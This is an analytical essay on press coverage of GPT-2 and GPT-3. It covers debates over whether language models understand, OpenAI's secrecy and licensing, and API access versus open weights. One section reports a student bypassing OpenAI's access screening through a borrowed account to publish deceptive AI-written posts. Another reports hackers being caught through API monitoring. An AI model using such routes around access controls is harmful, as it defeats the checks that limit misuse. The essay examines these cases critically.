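GPT-2 was therefore not literally a scrapbook. Marcus and Davis could fairly answer that they had written of "stitching variations" on existing text, and a close paraphrase would pass McCoy and colleagues' test as new because the test measures originality of form, not meaning. GPT-2 did worse on meaning. It described a 4-milliliter tank that holds 10.4 milliliters, and only 28% of the acronyms it invented suited the names they stood for, compared with 81% of those in the human text.

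These results may not fully apply to GPT-3, whose training text McCoy and colleagues could not get. Originality did not clearly vary across the four sizes of GPT-2, but GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger than the biggest of them. They also found that lower temperatures made the output less original, and many of Marcus and Davis's prompts were run at a temperature of zero.

The best direct evidence on GPT-3 is its arithmetic. Brown and colleagues gave it a few worked examples followed by a new sum. It got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.4% of three-digit additions and about 25% of four-digit ones. They then searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 can't have memorized most of the answers. Many of its errors were ones children make, such as not carrying the one. GPT-3 seems to have partly learned a procedure for addition, but it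 was very unreliable on longer numbers.

People could barely tell GPT-3's fake news stories from human-written ones. For the most convincing story, about a split in the United Methodist Church, only 12% of people judged correctly. Participants spotted a deliberately bad model's articles 86% of the time, so they were paying attention. Brown and colleagues used a program to select the articles, whereas someone had picked out the good ones in the Cornell study of GPT-2. The experiment shows that GPT-3 was fluent, but it provides almost no evidence about understanding, because a news story can be convincing without being true.

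### The debate over understanding

Four years later, Heaven published a long essay on the subject, Heaven (2024), *What is AI?*. It uses the phrase "completely mindless" again, in its account of an argument that the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020.

Bender and Koller held that meaning consists of words together with people's reasons for uttering them, and that a program trained only on text gets only the words. They imagined two people on neighboring islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which words tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander asks for help with a coconut catapult or a bear attack, it can't give a useful answer because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

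Bender and Koller predict that such a system will fail when something new comes up, and they also hold a view about what meaning is. The prediction has held up poorly. Language models train on a vast range of writing, including plenty about bears, and GPT-4 handled many situations that its testers believed were new. This doesn't affect the view about meaning, since Bender and Koller can still say that a perfect answer about the bear would be only words.

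The philosopher Ned Block had shown in 1981 why good answers can't settle the question. He imagined a machine with a stored reply to every possible question. It would seem brilliant but have "the intelligence of a toaster". On this view, intelligence depends on how a machine produces its answers. Heaven's scrapbook comparison was a guess about how GPT-3 produced its answers, and nobody could check it in 2020.

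Researchers have since learned a little about how other models work. Heaven reported that Ellie Pavlick's team at Brown University found that one model used the same internal encoding to get from France to Paris as from Poland to Warsaw. When Heaven remarked that this sounded almost smart, Pavlick said it was "literally a lookup table". But the model had built the table itself, unlike Block's machine. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) reports that researchers have identified procedures for finding relevant words earlier in a sentence, working out a word's grammatical role and doing simple arithmetic. Models sometimes use different procedures for slight variations of the same task, for no apparent reason. So models do more than stitch together snippets of text, though their procedures are much messier than a textbook method.

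These findings have persuaded some experts. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Scientific American, in *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*, that such a model is "certainly much more than a stochastic parrot", the term Bender and several co-authors coined in 2021 for a system that strings words together without reference to meaning. Bengio thought it builds some representation of the world, though probably not in the way people do. Bender (2026) remains unconvinced, arguing that the label "AI" lumps together separate systems, such as those for chess and protein folding, and creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. That is a fair complaint about marketing, but it doesn't fit GPT-3 well, because a single set of parameters did the translation, the arithmetic and the pastiche of Jerome.

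### Closer to true intelligence?

In February 2021, the magazine put GPT-3 on its annual list of the ten most important technologies. *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2021) called models of this kind "a big step toward AI that can better understand and interact with the world", which is hard to reconcile with the July 2020 subheading. It then said that GPT-3 "doesn't understand what it's writing", which is closer to Heaven's line. It also claimed that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on "most of the internet", but Brown and colleagues had kept little more than 1% of the 45 terabytes of web text they started with.

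In *Philosophers On GPT-3* (2020), a collection of short essays, the philosopher David Chalmers had already disagreed with the view in the subheading. GPT-3 was passable at many tasks, whereas earlier AI systems had been good at one, such as a board game, and it could pick up a task from a few examples. Chalmers took this as a sign of progress toward general intelligence.

Later models have borne Chalmers out. Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft, told Heaven that earlier models had failed when he gave them middle-school problems, such as what follows from xy = 0, and that he had suspected reasoning would require something fundamentally different. GPT-4 solved them, and wrote a proof in verse that there are infinitely many primes. By late 2026, OpenAI's models write substantial working programs and have proved mathematical statements that had been open for decades, which they could not have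 done by pasting together existing proofs. OpenAI gave these models a good deal of training beyond predicting text, so their abilities don't show that GPT-3 was already clever, but they do show that it was a step toward something far more capable. If "true intelligence" means competence, the subheading was wrong.

Heaven has changed his mind on part of this. In *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), he wrote that models "do not just memorize patterns they have seen" but come up with rules for new cases. His main example came from two OpenAI researchers, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, who were training a model to add. At first it memorized the sums it saw and failed on any others. After they accidentally left it running for days instead of hours, it could add numbers it had never seen together.

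He has kept the broader skepticism. In *What is AI?* he quoted his 2020 line that "the greatest trick AI ever pulled was convincing the world it exists" and added, "I still think that". His reason was that people are built to see intelligence in anything that behaves a certain way, whether it is there or not. People do have that tendency, and it is a good reason to distrust first impressions of a chatbot, but a much weaker reason to doubt a proof that a computer has checked.

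## How did the magazine report OpenAI's motives and its control of access?

Karen Hao visited OpenAI for three days in August 2019, while the company was still withholding the full GPT-2. *MIT Technology Review* published her profile, *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world*, in February 2020. Hao obtained internal documents and conducted nearly three dozen interviews, many with people who insisted on anonymity. She found a gap between "what the company publicly espouses and how it operates behind closed doors", and blamed it on competition and a growing need for money.

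Hao reported that many researchers doubted GPT-2 was advanced enough to be a threat. If it was, they wondered why OpenAI would announce it and then keep outsiders from examining it. Britt Paris, who studies disinformation at Rutgers University, told Hao that OpenAI seemed to be trying to "capitalize off of panic around AI". According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, that suspicion was common among machine-learning researchers. People working on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision to limit access, even if they did not think GPT-2 itself was especially risky.

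OpenAI insisted to Hao that withholding GPT-2 had not been a stunt. Staff had debated the plan beforehand, and the consensus was that it might have been slight overkill but would set a precedent for more dangerous research. Hao also sat in on a policy team meeting about its upcoming six-month report. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, described one passage as part of the "success-story framing". He suggested that the section open by saying that OpenAI had done something ambitious, that others were now replicating it, and that there were reasons to think it had been beneficial. The meeting took place six months after OpenAI withheld the model, so it is weak evidence of why OpenAI did so, but it is a good reason to read OpenAI's own reports on the episode as partly advocacy.

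Hao's best evidence of a gap was that while OpenAI was telling the public it withheld GPT-2 to prevent misuse, it was also withholding other research to stay ahead of its rivals. One of its teams was testing how much AI systems improve with more data and computing power. Hao reported that OpenAI hid the results for about six months because it saw them as its main competitive advantage, and that it told employees and interns not to reveal them. It did not publish a paper on them until January 2020. The results were part of the case for building a model as large as GPT-3.

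Summaries of the profile differed in how harsh they made it sound. *OpenAI Under Fire*, an item in the AI newsletter The Batch, said that, according to the magazine, OpenAI had "swapped its ideals for cash". The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) noted that Hao stopped short of dismissing the company's humanitarian mission. This second summary is closer to the profile, in which Hao wrote that competition and the pursuit of funding had eroded OpenAI's ideals over time.

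Some readers sympathetic to OpenAI thought the article was unfair. Several belonged to the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about the long-term risks of AI. They shared a comment by Rao Kambhampati, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and a past critic of OpenAI, who thought the article had the tone of a hit piece but contained no revelation that justified it. One reader advised others not to trust Hao in future.

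Another reader replied that the tone was harsher than the content, but that the two main criticisms were reasonable. People will expect a company called OpenAI to be open, and its announcements did exaggerate. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, for example, OpenAI wrote that the two companies would develop a platform "which will scale to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), not that they hoped it would. Someone else pointed out that critics had made the same complaint about IBM's medical AI and about self-driving cars.

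Kambhampati had a point about tone, since the profile compares OpenAI's charter, its 2018 statement of principles, to scripture. But the profile did reveal the hidden research results, and OpenAI's chief executive took it more seriously than these readers did.

### Altman's email

In May 2025 the magazine published an extract from Hao's book *Empire of AI* that describes what happened after the profile appeared. Sam Altman emailed OpenAI's staff that the article was "clearly bad", though not catastrophic. He accepted as "a fair criticism" that people's perception of OpenAI differed from the reality, but mostly proposed to fix this by explaining the company better. He suggested ignoring the article for a few weeks and then stressing OpenAI's commitment to its original principles. He wrote that this might also be a good opportunity to talk about the API as "a strategy for openness and benefit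 sharing". He was most troubled that someone had leaked internal documents.

OpenAI launched the API four months later. The API shared benefits, since a small company could use GPT-3 without owning the computers to run it. It is harder to call the API open in the sense that mattered to OpenAI's critics, because outsiders still could not inspect the model. The email shows that Altman saw how the API could help OpenAI's image, but not that OpenAI built it for that reason.

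OpenAI did not speak to Hao again for three years, so she covered the first months of outside access to GPT-3 without the company's cooperation. It later went silent again, and Hao told Big Think that its only response to her book was an indirect post by Altman shortly before publication.

Hao's account of GPT-2 also became harsher. In her August 2019 report for MIT Technology Review, she wrote that some researchers considered the withholding a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, and she included OpenAI's answer. In the book extract, she calls it a "confusing decision to withhold GPT‑2 and brag about it". A memoir has more room for opinion than a news report, and OpenAI certainly publicized the model. But by writing "brag", Hao sides with the critics on a question that the profile had left open, and she gives no new evidence in the extract about why OpenAI made the decision.

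Later evidence supports the wider claim that OpenAI's practice drifted from its promises. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation based on memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who once led its safety work. By Tech Brew's summary, its thesis was that OpenAI systematically abandoned its safety-first mission as it grew. Both men now run competing laboratories, which calls for some caution, but they wrote these documents while at OpenAI.

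### A fake blog and a borrowed account

In August 2020 Hao reported on a small experiment that got around OpenAI's screening of GPT-3 users. Liam Porr, a computer science student at the University of California, Berkeley, had applied for the private beta but did not wait for an answer. He asked AI researchers there, found a PhD student who already had access, and wrote a short script for the student to run.

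Porr wrote a headline and an introduction for each blog post, and GPT-3 produced several complete versions. He then posted one under a false name, with little or no editing. Porr thought GPT-3 was good at "pretty language" but bad at logic, so he chose productivity and self-help, where he expected readers not to demand much logic. He modeled his headlines on ones that were already popular. His first post, which advised unproductive people to stop overthinking, reached first place on Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers. Porr said he went from the idea to a viral post in a couple of hours.

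Only three or four of the dozens of people who commented on the post there suspected that a program had written it, and other users promptly voted those comments down. Porr confessed about two weeks later.

The magazine's headline said the blog had "fooled tens of thousands", but Porr had counted about 26,000 visitors, not people fooled. Many of them may have read only a few lines, and a visitor who noticed something odd had no particular reason to say so. People also vote for links on Hacker News partly because they like the headline, as Porr himself had written. The comments are better evidence, since those readers cared enough to respond and mostly did not notice anything odd.

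Porr's case shows that approving applicants one by one does not control whom they help. Porr needed only one acquaintance with access and no technical trick. The case doesn't show that the restrictions were useless, because OpenAI could have traced the requests to the student's account and closed it, which would have been impossible with a downloaded model. One success also doesn't show how many people gave up at the application form. Porr's project was mild compared with the spam and political propaganda that OpenAI feared, and a stranger might have been less willing to lend an account for those.

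Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, whose tests of GPT-3's common sense the magazine published eight days later, gained access the same way. They wrote in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that OpenAI had put off their repeated requests indefinitely while giving access widely to the media. They called this "a serious breach of scientific ethics". Because a colleague had to run their prompts for them, they tested fewer examples than they wanted and warned that they might have missed serious problems.

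Marcus and Davis's complaint is partly persuasive. OpenAI had good reason to screen people who wanted to generate text in bulk, but two academics looking for errors posed almost no danger. The screening seems to have slowed them more than it slowed Porr. OpenAI may simply have been overwhelmed, since it said in September that it had received tens of thousands of applications. Even so, a company that admits journalists before known critics will tend to get friendlier first reviews, whether or not it intends to.

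### The license to Microsoft

On 22 September 2020 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that Microsoft would license GPT-3. Microsoft called the license exclusive and said the deal would help it expand its cloud business "in a way that democratizes AI technology". The headline and opening sentence of OpenAI's announcement did not use the word "exclusive".

Hao covered the deal the next day in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020). Hao explained that only Microsoft would get GPT-3's underlying code and be able to modify the model and build it into its own products. Other customers could still send text to GPT-3 through the API, although the headline could suggest that they were losing access.

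The subheading said that OpenAI, once supposed to benefit humanity, was now "simply benefiting one of the richest companies in the world", and GeekWire repeated this in its report on reactions to the deal. "Simply" is an exaggeration, because the API had other customers. Hao argued more convincingly in the article itself that the most advanced AI needed so much computing power that only the wealthiest companies could afford it, which gave them great influence over research and over the algorithms people use. OpenAI had seemed to offer an alternative that relied on neither corporate nor government money, but now it depended on Microsoft.

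Two statements in the article's account of OpenAI's history need correcting. Hao wrote that OpenAI "chose not to release" GPT-2 but did not mention that it had published the full model ten months before the article. The next few lines report speculation that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 to license it later. Publishing the model is evidence against that theory, although other groups had built their own versions by then, which left OpenAI less to sell. Hao also wrote that OpenAI had raised its first billion dollars as a nonprofit. Backers had pledged that sum, but OpenAI's later figures show that it received roughly $135 million in donations. The lower figure would have strengthened the article's case that OpenAI needed a rich partner.

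OpenAI had commercial and safety reasons to keep GPT-3's weights secret, and it openly listed both. Secrecy made the model easier to sell and easier to police, so we can't tell from the decision alone which reason mattered more.

### The case for and against API access

OpenAI (2024) made its fullest case for API access in a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which was studying whether the government should restrict the publication of model weights. As an example of misuse it had stopped, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had found hackers working for foreign states who were using its models to help with cyberattacks, and had cut them off. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI knowing.

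The example shows that monitoring can catch people, but it is weaker evidence of how much harm this prevented. When OpenAI first announced the case, it said its models gave such hackers only limited help beyond what other tools already offered. The hackers could also switch to another developer's model.

The other main argument is that a developer can't take back weights it has published, or stop people from removing the safeguards it built in. So starting with an API is sensible when the dangers are uncertain, because the developer can still publish the weights later.

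Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, has developed this argument more generally. *Artefacts of Intelligence* compares several "knowledge control regimes", or sets of rules about who may have a piece of research and on what terms. In a related paper, *Structured Access*, he argued that developers had been choosing between publishing everything and publishing nothing, when they could let people use a model without letting them copy or alter it. This is possible with software but not with a scientific paper, because no one can take back what a reader has learned from it.

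One objection to the arrangement is that it gives a private company a great deal of power. The company decides who may use the model, which uses are acceptable and whether its critics get access, and it can read what its customers send. Another objection is that an API lets researchers see only a model's answers. OpenAI conceded in its comment that published weights help academics study models' internals and let people run models on their own devices. Shevlane answered that developers could build interfaces that give researchers deeper access than ordinary customers get. This would help with the second objection, but the company would still choose the researchers.

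Restricting a model to an API also controls its use only until someone else publishes an equivalent. In July 2022 BigScience, an international group of researchers, released the weights of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. OpenAI therefore had about two years before outsiders released a model of GPT-3's size, compared with six months before they published a full-size copy of GPT-2. That was long enough to learn something about how people misuse such models, which OpenAI says it did.

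OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it saw a place for both methods. It had already published the weights of Whisper, which transcribes speech, and in August 2025 it released its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2. Altman had postponed that release for more safety tests, saying the company could not take the weights back. This was also a reason not to publish GPT-3, but by 2025 many capable models were available to download, so releasing another made less difference.

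### Rewriting the history of GPT-2

In March 2025 OpenAI published *How we think about safety and alignment*, which used GPT-2 as an example of an approach the company no longer followed. OpenAI said it had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap. Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety Narrative* quotes OpenAI as saying that preparing for such a leap meant treating existing systems with "outsized caution" relative to their apparent power. OpenAI now expected gradual progress and preferred to release systems step by step and learn from each one.

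Fortune (2025) reported that Brundage, who had left OpenAI the previous year after heading its policy research, accused it of "rewriting history". He said that the GPT-2 release already followed the step-by-step approach, since OpenAI had published the model in stages and shared what it learned. He argued that this did not depend on expecting a sudden leap, and that the caution, though probably unnecessary in hindsight, was not irresponsible given what people knew in 2019. He worried that OpenAI was creating a burden of proof that would require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger from anyone who wanted to delay a release.

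OpenAI's earlier account supports Brundage on the main point. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI described the GPT-2 release as an experiment that gave it the confidence to publish the weights, and it praised gradual deployment "across both product releases and weight releases". A year later, it presented the same release as the opposite of gradual deployment.

Brundage went too far in denying any connection with the old view. Jack Clark had defended the staged release to Hao in 2019 as practice for handling artificial general intelligence, and the profile reported that staff thought it might have been slight overkill, which is close to "outsized caution". Brundage also had a stake in the question, because he had helped write the success story. But he is right about the burden of proof. If a company delays a release and nothing bad happens, the delay may have been unnecessary or it may have worked,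 and we can't tell which from the outcome alone.

### The comparison in 2026

GPT-2 has become a standard example for people who think AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would offer a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Within hours, a Hacker News user reposted a 2019 Slate article, *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*. One commenter's list of "classic OpenAI moments" included GPT-2 and an early image generator that the company had supposedly found too scary. The commenter complained of years of hype but also said they used and loved OpenAI's coding tool.

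The comparison is a fair reminder that a company can gain attention by restricting a model, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a particular restriction makes sense. In 2019 OpenAI was guessing what people might do with fluent text, and said so. Anthropic's model had already found serious flaws in widely used operating systems and web browsers, and software makers could check each one. Anthropic gave those companies early access so they could repair the flaws before attackers had a similar tool.
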